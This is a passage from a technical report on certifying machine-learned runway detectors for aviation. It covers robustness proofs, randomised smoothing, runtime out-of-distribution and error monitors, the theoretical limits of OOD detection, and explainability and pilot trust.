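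A wider version of the network for two levels had a higher ordinary accuracy (85.4 percent) but a lower certified accuracy (60.3 percent). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of the images. Some of the apparent loss in accuracy from robustness is therefore due to the difficulty of proving it, and faster verifiers would reduce that part.

A safety engineer might accept lower average accuracy in return for fewer dangerous failures. But this training protects against small, independent changes to every pixel. It may not help when an aircraft approaches a wet runway under a low sun, and the lost accuracy could make the model perform worse there. The makers would have to test whether the trade-off helps in the conditions their hazard analysis identified.

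### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and reports the most common answer. The guarantee applies to that answer, not to the network's answer on the original image.

Suppose the noise in each input value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The vote cannot change for any altered image within the distance

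R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so many small changes can add up to a large distance.

This is because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the network has a flat boundary between its answers at right angles to the shift, and even then the leading answer stays ahead until the shift reaches R.

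With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the conversions give 2.326 and −2.326, so R is 0.125 × 4.652, or about 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they all change by the same amount, each can move by 0.58/√150,528, which is 0.0015, or about 0.4 of one level out of 255. If the change is confined to a smear covering 1 percent of the image, each value in the smear can move by nearly four levels. If only one value changes, it can move by 148 levels.

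The makers have to estimate p_A from a sample. If the network gives the same answer on all of 690 noisy copies, they can claim that p_A is at least 0.99 with a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. At ten images a second, the aircraft's computer would have to run the network 6,900 times a second. Doubling the radius with the same noise would require p_A to exceed 0.999998, and showing this would take about four million copies per image.

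Stronger noise also increases the radius, but noise of 0.25 already has a standard deviation of 64 levels, enough to make a photograph look very grainy. A detector will lose detail in such images, and faint edge lines are among the first details lost. For corner positions, the system can report the median of the noisy answers instead of a vote, but the trade-off between radius and detail remains.

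### Fog and the meaning of distance

All three kinds of proof usually assume that images with similar pixel values mean the same thing, and that the changes engineers care about alter pixel values only slightly. Fog is a good test of both assumptions.

Suppose a light haze moves every pixel value a tenth of the way towards a pale grey. If the values start about 0.4 away from that grey, each moves by 0.04, or ten levels. The distance between the clear and hazy images is 0.04 × √150,528, or about 15.5. This is 27 times the radius in the smoothing example, so the certificate does not cover the haze. The detector may still handle the haze well, but its makers would need other evidence to show that.

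A larger radius would not solve the problem. If the runway's edge lines cover 1 percent of the image, erasing them by changing their values by 0.4 also gives a distance of 15.5. Any radius that includes the light haze therefore also includes an image without edge lines. A detector that gave the same corners for every image within that radius could not be relying on the lines to find the corners.

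The best approach is to prove robustness over the natural change itself. The hazy images form a path, x(t) = (1 − t)x + t × grey, with t between 0 and 0.1. A verifier then has to check the range of one variable, t, instead of 150,528 independent changes. Along a straight path, the output of a ReLU network is made up of straight segments, so a program can find and check every point where the slope changes. The same method works for changes in brightness and contrast. However, the result depends on how well the formula matches real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones and puts a glow around lights, so the makers would have to compare the formula with photographs.

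Rotation and camera movement produce curved paths, which are harder to verify. The 2026 competition tested the indoor classifiers on camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. At that size, covering one degree of rotation would take about 2,000 proofs, and covering one degree around each of three axes would take eight billion. The competition also simplified the problem by giving each pixel its own upper and lower limit across the movement. These limits allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces, so some of the six counterexamples may not correspond to any real view.

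Another approach uses a generator, a network that produces images from a few numbers. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced a taxiing example in which a generator produces the camera's view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. They joined the generator to the steering network, so verifiers have to deal with only four inputs. Researchers at Stony Brook University later adapted the combined network for the competition. In 2026, several programs settled all 60 questions about it, and the steering output stayed within the required limits in 59. These proofs cover meaningful changes on an airfield, but only in scenes the generator can produce, so they exclude a wet taxiway if the generator never learned to produce one.

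### From sampled images to the whole ODD

Like the MLEAP consortium, EASA regards formal proofs as local for now, meaning that each proof covers only small changes to a particular input. For ACAS Xu, engineers can cover the whole input space. If they divide each of its five inputs into ten ranges, they get 100,000 boxes, and they can prove something about every one. Dividing a 224 by 224 colour image the same way gives 10^150,528 boxes. Most contain static that no camera would record, but nobody can specify which ones contain runways, so engineers can't limit the proofs to those.

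Katz and colleagues also defined global robustness, which requires any two inputs within a given distance to produce nearly the same scores. To prove it, they placed two copies of a network side by side. Global robustness would remove the need to choose sample points, but the proof involves twice as many units and must cover the whole input space. They could prove it only for small networks.

The runway detector's makers can treat each local proof as a test result. If they draw 10,000 independent images from the operating distribution and prove robustness around every one, then by the 3/n rule they can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.03 percent of images lack this property. This is stronger than 10,000 ordinary passes because each proof covers small changes to the image as well as the image itself. But the result still depends on representative data, and the limit of about 3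 × 10⁻⁴ is statistical, however rigorous the individual proofs are.

### From the verified model to the deployed one

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so two machines can get different outputs from identical weights.

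Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, one program, CORA, was credited with 908 proofs instead of 926, presumably because newly accepted counterexamples contradicted the others. In 2026, the organisers required inputs to obey their limits exactly and allowed an error of up to 0.0001 in outputs, but a counterexample that needed this allowance could not overturn another program's proof. These rules make the scoring repeatable but do not establish which machine is right. Reluplex has a related weakness. It uses rounded arithmetic for speed and periodically corrects the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge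 that this does not guarantee a valid proof.

Deployment usually changes the network more than rounding does. Engineers may quantise the network to fit it on the aircraft's computer, replacing its 32-bit weights with 8-bit ones that can take only 256 values. If the weights range from −1 to 1, each can change by up to 0.004. In a unit that adds 1,000 inputs of size 1, the total could change by almost 4, although most of the error usually cancels out.

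EASA's concept paper addresses these gaps by asking applicants to assess how quantisation and similar steps affect the model. If a step changes the model's behaviour, they should repeat the verification of the trained model. They should also list the properties that must still hold after conversion and check that they do. EASA expects this check to require formal methods. Unless applicants do all the verification on the aircraft's computer, they should also examine how it differs from the computer used for training.

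The cleanest solution is to verify the quantised network with the arithmetic it will use in flight. Otherwise, the makers need a margin to cover the difference between the trained and deployed networks. Suppose they prove that, within a given radius, the trained detector's corners move by at most 1.5 pixels and the deployed detector's corners are never more than 0.2 pixels from the trained detector's. The deployed corners can then move by at most 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9 pixels, which meets a limit of two. The 0.2 is added twice because the detectors can differ on both the original input and the changed one.

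The 0.2 bound must hold for every image within the radius, so comparing the two detectors on test images is not enough. A verifier has to analyse both networks together. Engineers can state such properties in the file format introduced for the 2026 competition, but analysing two networks together is harder than analysing one.

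## Invalid and out-of-distribution inputs

Conventional software can use fixed rules to reject bad input. If an altitude message contains a letter where a digit should be, or reports 90,000 feet for an airliner, the program discards it and reports a fault. The runway detector's arithmetic, however, turns any 786,432 numbers into four corners, even if the numbers come from a hangar wall or a broken cable instead of a runway. Classifiers have the same problem because most of them scale their scores to add up to 1. One trained only on cats and dogs must therefore divide its confidence between cat and dog even when the photograph shows a frog.

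A runtime monitor must therefore catch foreign inputs before the autopilot acts on them, as the fifth premise of the safety argument requires. The monitor is a separate function that judges during operation whether to trust the detector's input or output. It has to look for different things depending on what is wrong.

| Problem | Meaning | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | The sensor or data link has failed, or the format is wrong | The camera freezes and repeats one image for three seconds |
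| Input outside the ODD | A listed condition is out of range | The aircraft arrives twenty minutes after sunset |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) input | The image is unlike those the training distribution produces | Sand surrounds the runway, but every training runway had grass |
| Model error | The output is outside its tolerance | On an ordinary midday approach, the detector reports the corners of a parallel taxiway |

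These problems can occur separately. The image of the desert runway is OOD, but the detector may still place the corners perfectly because the white paint contrasts with the tarmac as usual. The midday approach is in-distribution, since the training data contain hundreds like it, but the detector gets it wrong. The frozen image looks normal and the detector may place the corners in it correctly, but after three seconds the aircraft has moved about 210 metres, so those corners are out of date. Software can detect this fault by comparing successive images, because a working camera's noise makes two identical ones very unlikely.

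Most researchers call any input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Dario and colleagues use the term only for inputs inside the operational design domain (ODD), so that their categories of input do not overlap.

### How monitors work

The simplest monitor raises an alarm if a measured ODD parameter is out of range. Engineers can verify such rules in the conventional way, but the rules miss anything that is not one of the listed parameters, such as the painted-over edge lines.

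Other monitors learn what normal looks like:

1. The engineers run the detector on its training images and record some quantity for each, such as its confidence.
2. They describe the range of values that normal images produce.
3. They set a threshold, often one that accepts 95 percent of normal images.
4. In flight, the monitor calculates the same quantity for each new image and raises an alarm if it is beyond the threshold.

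The quantity a monitor measures determines what it can detect. Suppose a network gives raw scores z₁ to z_K to K classes. Its confidence in class k is e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j). If "runway" scores 10 and "background" scores 5, the confidence in "runway" is 99.3 percent. Scores of 2 and −3 give the same confidence, although the evidence for both classes is much weaker. The energy score, −ln Σ e^(z_j), preserves this difference, at about −10 for the first pair and −2 for the second. Neither score detects a confident mistake, which can happen when a clearly visible old edge line produces strong evidence for the wrong corners.

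Some monitors take the list of numbers z that an inner layer of the network computes for an image and measure its distance from μ, the average of z over the training images. The Mahalanobis distance, √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), measures this in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between the numbers through their covariance matrix Σ. A method that needs less computation records the lowest and highest value of each number across the training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces a number outside its range. Both methods miss features that the network has learned to ignore, as well as a streak of sunlight that it represents as an ordinary edge.

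An autoencoder is a second network, trained to compress normal images into a few numbers and rebuild them. It should rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the image and its copy triggers the alarm. However, the difference is usually an average over all pixels, so it has the same weakness as pixel distance in the fog example. A copy that loses the edge lines can score no worse than one that is slightly too bright everywhere.

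An ensemble is a group of detectors trained from different random weights. If five of them place the corners differently, at least some are wrong. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs one network several times with different units switched off at random. In conformal prediction, a margin that becomes too wide can also serve as a warning. Ensembles miss errors that their members share. If all five were trained on the same wrong labels, they will agree on the old edge lines.

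### Three monitors on a vision-based landing system

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on a working runway detector. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small network that draws a box around each object it finds, on synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. Their ODD monitor covered a cone of approach positions between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with limits on the aircraft's angles. They kept only the 7,868 of the public data set's 12,212 training images that met those limits.

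The monitors worked in series:

- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone.
- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training data.
- The error monitor put boxes around the values in the network's last layer, using only detections that had been correct.

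The system was tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. On 20.2 percent of the images, the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it. A box matched if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 percent of the area the two boxes covered together.

| Monitors | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
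| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and error | 7.4% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The two middle columns are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them. The three monitors together removed 48 percent of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that they complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 40.8 percent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed 41 percent of the errors.

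Only the error monitor was clearly better than chance. The detector was wrong on 38 percent of the images that the error monitor rejected, compared with 22 percent for the ODD monitor and 21 percent for the OOD monitor. The comparison is not quite fair to the ODD monitor, whose purpose is to enforce a boundary. Still, that monitor's result suggests that the detector worked almost as well outside the cone as inside it.

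The second experiment used the same images, degraded by excess brightness, one of two kinds of blur, fog or noise, each at three strengths. The OOD monitor caught most of the errors, often all of them, but in six of the fifteen conditions it did so by rejecting practically every image. In the thickest fog it rejected 95 percent of images, although the detector was right on 71 percent. On medium-strength frosted blur, which resembles ice on a window, the detector was wrong on 39 percent of images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of those errors.

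The error monitor did worse on most of the damaged images. Under the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6 percent of images, and the monitor caught the failure on only 4.7 percent of all images. The monitor examines values attached to each detection, so it presumably had nothing to examine when the detector found no runway.

Dario and colleagues consider heavy rejection of damaged images acceptable because such damage is rare. That seems reasonable for a failing camera, but less so for mild haze that the detector can handle. They acknowledge that their monitors reject too many good images to be suitable for safety-critical use. The monitors were deliberately simple, and the synthetic images had no weather data for the ODD monitor to check, so better designs may well improve on these figures.

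### Using what engineers know about the conditions

A detector can report high confidence in conditions that its makers know to be dangerous. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) therefore combines the model's uncertainty with the current conditions and a hazard analysis. Its example is automated valet parking, in which an empty car drives itself to a parking space.

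One method starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object. A fault tree, a diagram that joins causes with "and" and "or", traces the hazard back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, sun angle and speed. The method then converts the tree into a Bayesian network, in which each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulation can refine them. Other parts of the network represent how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how uncertain the model is under Monte Carlo dropout, and how adequate the tests were. As the car drives, the system enters the current conditions into the network and calculates how far to trust the object detector.

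Suppose the runway detector's tabulated failure rate is 5 percent when the sun is low and the runway is wet, and 0.1 percent otherwise. If the sun is low and the weather report gives a 50 percent chance that the runway is wet, the estimated failure rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 2.55%, about 25 times the ordinary rate. This estimate does not depend on the detector's confidence.

This is a sensible use of knowledge that other monitors ignore, but the evidence for it is thin. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated it in a driving simulator and report no error rates, so it is unclear whether low confidence coincides with mistakes. They also used simulated drives to learn tighter ODD limits, and some of the results look wrong. For fast driving in heavy rain, one pair of learned rules puts fog with visibility up to 2,615 metres inside the ODD and greater visibility outside it. Better visibility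 should not make a car less safe, so the rule is probably an artefact of the simulated data. The rules are readable, so a reviewer could remove this one.

### When foreign inputs are rare

Suppose that one image in 10,000 is out-of-distribution (OOD), and that a monitor flags 95 percent of OOD images and 5 percent of ordinary images. In 10,000 images it will flag on average 0.95 OOD images and about 500 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is true. At ten images a second, the crew would get a false alarm about every two seconds. For at least half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag at most about one ordinary image in 10,500.

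Benchmarks tend to hide how many of a monitor's alarms would be false in use. A typical benchmark mixes test images from the collection the network was trained on with images from another collection, such as photographs of house numbers, and measures how well the monitor separates them. A common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary image gets a more normal score than a randomly chosen foreign one. It does not depend on how often foreign images occur, so when they are rare, almost all the alarms from a monitor with an excellent AUC can still be false.

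The 95 percent detection rate is also harder to establish than the 5 percent false-alarm rate. Engineers can measure false alarms on ordinary data, but as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out, nobody has a representative sample of everything a monitor should catch. Simple checks on known conditions are easier to quantify. In that paper's example, half of all uses of a vehicle component outside its intended scope happen because the vehicle has left Germany. If a location check detects 99 percent of those, it catches 49.5 percent of all out-of-scope use. The 50 percent figure is still an estimate, but experts can use data on where people drive to debate it.

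### Filtering over time

A system can reduce false alarms by reacting only after the monitor flags several images. Suppose it reacts only when the monitor has flagged at least eight of the last ten. If each ordinary image has an independent 5 percent chance of being flagged, the probability that ten ordinary images trigger a reaction is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. If that chance is 95 percent for each out-of-distribution image, the probability that ten of them trigger a reaction is about 99 percent.

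The filter adds a delay of 0.8 seconds, the time needed to collect eight images. An airliner covers about 56 metres in that time, and the autopilot may be steering by wrong corners throughout. The system can limit the damage by checking that each answer is physically possible, since a real runway cannot jump forty metres sideways between two images. A slow drift of the corners would pass that check, and a foreign input that lasts half a second would pass the filter because it fills only five of the ten places.

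Like Pai's calculation for the taxiway signs, the figure of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ depends on the images being independent. If an unusual but harmless hangar triggers the monitor throughout an approach, all ten images are flagged and the filter doesn't remove the false alarm. In the worst case, the 5 percent of images that are falsely flagged all fall on the same approaches, and one landing in twenty ends in a false alarm. Filtering removes false alarms that come and go between images, so engineers have to measure how many do so over whole approaches.

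### What a monitor can learn from normal data

Better methods can reduce both kinds of error, but there is a limit to what any method can guarantee from normal examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when OOD detection is learnable. Roughly, it is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough normal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate for every pair of normal and foreign distributions under consideration.

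Fang, Li and colleagues proved that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable if the pairs of normal and foreign distributions are unrestricted, because the two distributions may overlap. If a hazy image could come from either, whether a monitor should accept it depends on how common foreign inputs are, which can't be learned from normal examples. The longer journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), also shows that ruling out overlap is often not enough. It gives conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when foreign images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

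Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that the theory need not be so pessimistic if the definition of learnability is relaxed to let the number of training examples depend on the case. If every foreign input lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one, the monitor can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It then never accepts a foreign input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all normal ones.

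Without such a gap, or some other restriction, even the relaxed version fails. A new image that matches no training example could be normal or foreign, and the training data are consistent with both. If a share α of inputs is foreign, Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learning rule can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α). For α = 1/10,000, that is 0.00009999. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 0.0001, so in the worst case learning barely improves on it.

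These theorems describe worst cases over all possible distributions, and real images are less difficult. A monitor can easily learn to recognise a dark image or a failed sensor. But the theorems rule out a general claim that it will catch every out-of-distribution input. To make such a claim, the makers of the runway detector would have to assume a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, which is doubtful because a wet runway and a dry one can look very similar.

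### Novelty or error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should reject inputs on which the model is wrong, which they call "out of model scope", rather than novel inputs, because wrong answers are what endanger an aircraft. They also find novelty hard to define. When they brightened photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. Nobody can say at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution, although anyone with the labels can identify the wrong answers.

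They tested the argument on 27 combinations of normal and foreign images, with two networks each. Because they knew which images were foreign, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. Even when the foreign images showed entirely new kinds of object, this detector usually missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, because those errors were on normal images. It missed more when the foreign images were altered versions of normal ones, and it also rejected many correct answers. The ranking of six real monitors depended on whether the researchers scored them on detecting foreign images or on detecting the network's errors.

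The argument is stronger with realistic proportions. If 100 of a million images are out-of-distribution (OOD) and the model gets all of those wrong, along with 0.4 percent of the rest, it makes about 4,100 errors. A perfect OOD detector would catch 100 of them, or 2.4 percent.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, also counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers, whatever their source. There are still reasons to keep novelty detection. Engineers can score an error monitor only on errors they have labelled, so unforeseen inputs are missing from that test too. The landing experiment, which shares several authors with the 2022 paper, showed how poorly an error monitor can do on damaged images when it relies on the damaged network's own values. An authority may also prefer to reject an out-of-distribution input that the model gets right,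 because no test evidence supports the answer.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the model's internal picture of the scene. EASA's guidance on monitoring names this "situation representation" alongside the input and the output, but the paper argues that it still lacks a monitor. The proposed monitor would discard an answer when the internal features on which the model is known to rely are absent. This could catch a confident answer given without those features. It would probably not catch an error caused by the old edge lines, because they produce real edge features in the wrong place.

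There is a good case for using both kinds of monitor with the runway detector, provided that the makers judge the combination by the dangerous errors it removes and the good approaches it interrupts.

### After the alarm

An alarm protects the aircraft only if something safer can take over. Two kilometres out, the system can ignore the detector, hold its course for a few seconds on inertial sensors, and warn the pilots, who can land by eye or climb away. At 300 metres, the aircraft is about four seconds from the threshold and the filter delays the alarm by nearly a second, so the makers might have the autopilot start the climb by itself. Climbing away has its own costs and risks, and if false alarms interrupt one landing in twenty, pilots will probably learn to distrust the alarms.

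Sometimes there is no safe fallback. A driverless car that stops in a motorway tunnel may be hit from behind. An aircraft short of fuel, with fog at every other airport, may have no better guidance than the detector output its monitor has just rejected. Following that output may then be the least bad choice, and the makers cannot claim that the monitor has removed the hazard. To claim credit for the monitor, they have to ensure that a fallback is in place before the approach begins, with fuel for a second attempt, guidance that does not depend on the camera, and a crew ready to take over. If any of these is missing, the aircraft should not start an approach that depends on the detector.

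## Explainability

When a monitor rejects an approach, the detector's developers will want to know what went wrong. The pilots and the authority may want to know too, and an investigator will after an accident. The last premise of the safety argument is that these people understand how the detector reaches its output well enough to judge whether the other premises hold.

Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a model reached its output. EASA adds that the information should be suitably detailed and arrive at the right time. Some engineers use "interpretability" as a synonym, but many researchers reserve it for models that a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree. Explainability differs from traceability and from verification, which checks whether a model meets a requirement.

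A model can have one of these properties without the others. A decision tree with two branches can be easy to follow and still be wrong. Proofs show that the ACAS Xu networks never give certain advice in certain encounters, but nobody can explain how the networks' weights produce their advice. Developers can trace a requirement about wet runways to 1,000 images of wet runways without knowing what the network learned from them.

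### Who needs an explanation

| Person | Question | Time available | Useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why are the corners wrong at this airport? | Weeks | The features of the image that move the corners |
| Certifier | Do the tests cover what the detector relies on? | Months | Tested claims about those features, and known failures |
| Pilot | Should I follow this guidance? | Seconds | The reported corners drawn over the camera image, and warnings |
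| Investigator | Why did the aircraft steer left? | Months | The recorded images and outputs, and the exact network |

EASA puts developers, certifiers and investigators in one group because they all want detail about the model's inner workings and have time to study it. It treats explanations for pilots and other operators separately, since these have to suit the task they are doing.

Investigators depend most on records. EASA wants recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. The 670 images of one approach would take about half a gigabyte uncompressed. With these images and the frozen network, an investigator can replay the approach on a computer and change one thing at a time. After the Tempe crash, the record of the car's changing classifications exposed a serious design fault without anyone having to explain how the software arrived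 at each classification.

### Attribution and counterfactuals

Attribution methods divide responsibility for an output among parts of the input. The simplest saliency map uses the derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ, where y might be the predicted horizontal position of one corner and xᵢ one pixel value. Bright spots mark pixels where a small change would move the predicted corner. The derivative is exact, but it describes only small changes. If the detector relies on a whole edge line, altering one pixel of that line may have no effect, because the remaining pixels are enough.

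Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle such combinations better. Suppose the aircraft is 300 metres from a runway. The runway's true left edge line is at pixel 210, and an old, painted-over line shows through at pixel 194. The developers digitally remove the lines and record where the detector puts the corner.

| Lines left in the image | Reported position |
|---|---|
| Neither | 205 |
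| New line only | 210 |
| Old line only | 194 |
| Both | 196 |

The new line moves the corner by +5 pixels if it is added first and by +2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, +3.5. The old line moves the corner by −11 or −14, so its value is −12.5. The two values add up to −9, the difference between 205 and 196. The developers now know that the old line moves the corner nearly six metres to the left, and they know which images they should collect.

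The calculation becomes harder with more features. Twenty image regions have about a million combinations and a hundred have about 10³⁰, so programs have to sample the combinations. The values also depend on what replaces a removed region. A grey patch makes the image unlike any in the training data, so the values may reflect the detector's response to grey patches.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, without the old line, the detector would have placed the runway corner 14 pixels further right. Anyone can check this by altering the image and running the detector on it. But a search for the smallest change tends to find an adversarial example, from which developers learn little about runways, so they have to restrict the search to realistic changes. Finding one realistic change does not rule out others, such as a shadow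 that might move the corner just as far.

### Looking inside the network

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues published a method for testing whether a network uses a concept that people can name. For "wet runway", developers would proceed as follows:

1. They collect images of wet runways and of dry ones.
2. They record the list of numbers z that an inner layer computes for each image, and find the direction v that best separates the two groups.
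3. For each test image, they calculate ∇y(z) · v, the rate at which the output changes as z moves in the "wet" direction.
4. They count how often this rate is positive, and compare the count with results for randomly chosen sets of images.

If the predicted corner moves right on 900 of 1,000 images, wetness has a consistent effect on the prediction. The method can test only concepts that somebody has thought of. If the wet images were also darker, v represents darkness as well as wetness.

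Other researchers look for units, or groups of units, that respond to recognisable features. EASA mentions methods of this kind, including a search for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, but calls its list illustrative. A unit that responds to edge lines may not affect the corners the network predicts, so researchers also alter the unit and check whether the corners move. This gives evidence of cause and effect, at least for the images tested. Even if researchers find a mechanism that uses the edge lines, the network may also use something else. The proposed monitor of a landing system's internal features has the same limitation.

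### Testing the explanations

Explanations have exposed faults that ordinary tests would miss. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After the students saw which parts of each picture had influenced it, only three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

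In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described a similar fault that nobody had planted. A classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard benchmark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier's score did not reveal the problem. The runway detector could have an equivalent fault if every airport in both its training and test data had grass beside the runway.

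These cases do not show that saliency maps are generally faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erased everything the network had learned, so a faithful map should have changed completely. Plain gradients passed this test, but two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector. Anyone checking a runway detector hopes to see the runway's edges highlighted, but these methods might highlight them even if the network had learned nothing.

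In 2022, Adebayo and three colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model did not use. Ribeiro's students had an easier task because snow is easy to see and name. The reflection on a wet runway is probably harder to identify than snow but easier than a blurred background.

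### Pilots and controllers

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who receives it. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations of single predictions had no significant effect on trust compared with confidence scores alone. It also cites a review that found that user studies often gave inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance.

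In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their own experiments, including some with airline pilots. In interviews, the pilots worried less about transparency than about a system misjudging a complex situation and adding to their work when they were already busy. They said they would not trust its advice blindly, but rejected the idea of checking every recommendation.

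In one of these experiments, pilots had to choose an airport to divert to. One version of the system recommended an airport. Another gathered the relevant information in a table and continuously highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, leaving the choice to the pilots. The second version led to less overreliance, and pilots took about as long to decide. They decided faster only when they had both the highlights and a recommendation. Information that arrives while pilots are still thinking therefore seems more useful than advice they have to review afterwards. Zhang and Reicherts favour this approach, but their review gives no effect sizes, so the size of the benefit is unclear. In two other studies, they found that people relied on recommendations appropriately for easy decisions but much too heavily for hard ones.

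*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary study in which air traffic controllers judged two simulated agents. Hawk follows rules, Falcon optimises plans for several aircraft together, and neither learns from data. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a decision, and also showed Falcon's plans.

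The markings helped controllers diagnose mistakes. They saw, for instance, that Hawk counted it as a risk that one aircraft was catching up with another at 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. But nobody could see why Hawk, the simpler agent, kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have released. Falcon's full plans were "a lot to interpret". The controllers' trust depended mainly on whether they thought the agents controlled traffic well. This fits an earlier field study of British controllers, *Trustworthy AI* (2025), which describes how people build and maintain trust through everyday work. Procter and colleagues do not report the number of participants or test whether the display helped controllers catch unsafe instructions.

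EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, warns that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little. To distinguish these two problems, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators, separates how often people rightly adopt the system's answer from how often they rightly keep their own.

Suppose pilots disagree with the runway detector in 50 simulated approaches, and the detector is right in 40 of them. Without explanations, the pilots adopt its answer in 36 of those 40 and keep their own in four of the other ten. With explanations, they adopt its answer in 38 of the 40 and keep their own in two of the ten. The pilots are right 40 times in both cases, but with explanations they accept eight of the detector's ten wrong answers instead of six.

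On a real approach, the pilots have about four seconds left at 300 metres, which is too little time to study a heat map. EASA accepts that a real-time explanation may not help in a time-critical situation, and counts what pilots learn in training as a form of explanation given in advance. The makers could have the system draw the four reported corners over the camera image during the approach. A pilot could then see at a glance whether the corners are on the runway, although the overlay would not explain how the network found them.

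### Whether certification needs explanation

*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in the magazine Military and Aerospace Electronics, expresses the common view that engineers need explanations because they cannot trace a learned model's output through written logic, and that explanations also help regulators decide whether to trust the model. The premises are that certification rests on traceability and that learned weights cannot be traced to any requirement. The conclusion is that explanations must make up for the missing traceability.

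The first premise is mostly true of software, though authorities already accept statistical evidence for automatic landing and long service records for commercial processors. The second has wide support. In slides on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard for learned components, the drafters state that the design a machine develops is not directly traceable to functional needs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) agrees and adds that neural networks break the assumption of deterministic behaviour. This point is weaker, because a frozen network is deterministic apart from rounding.

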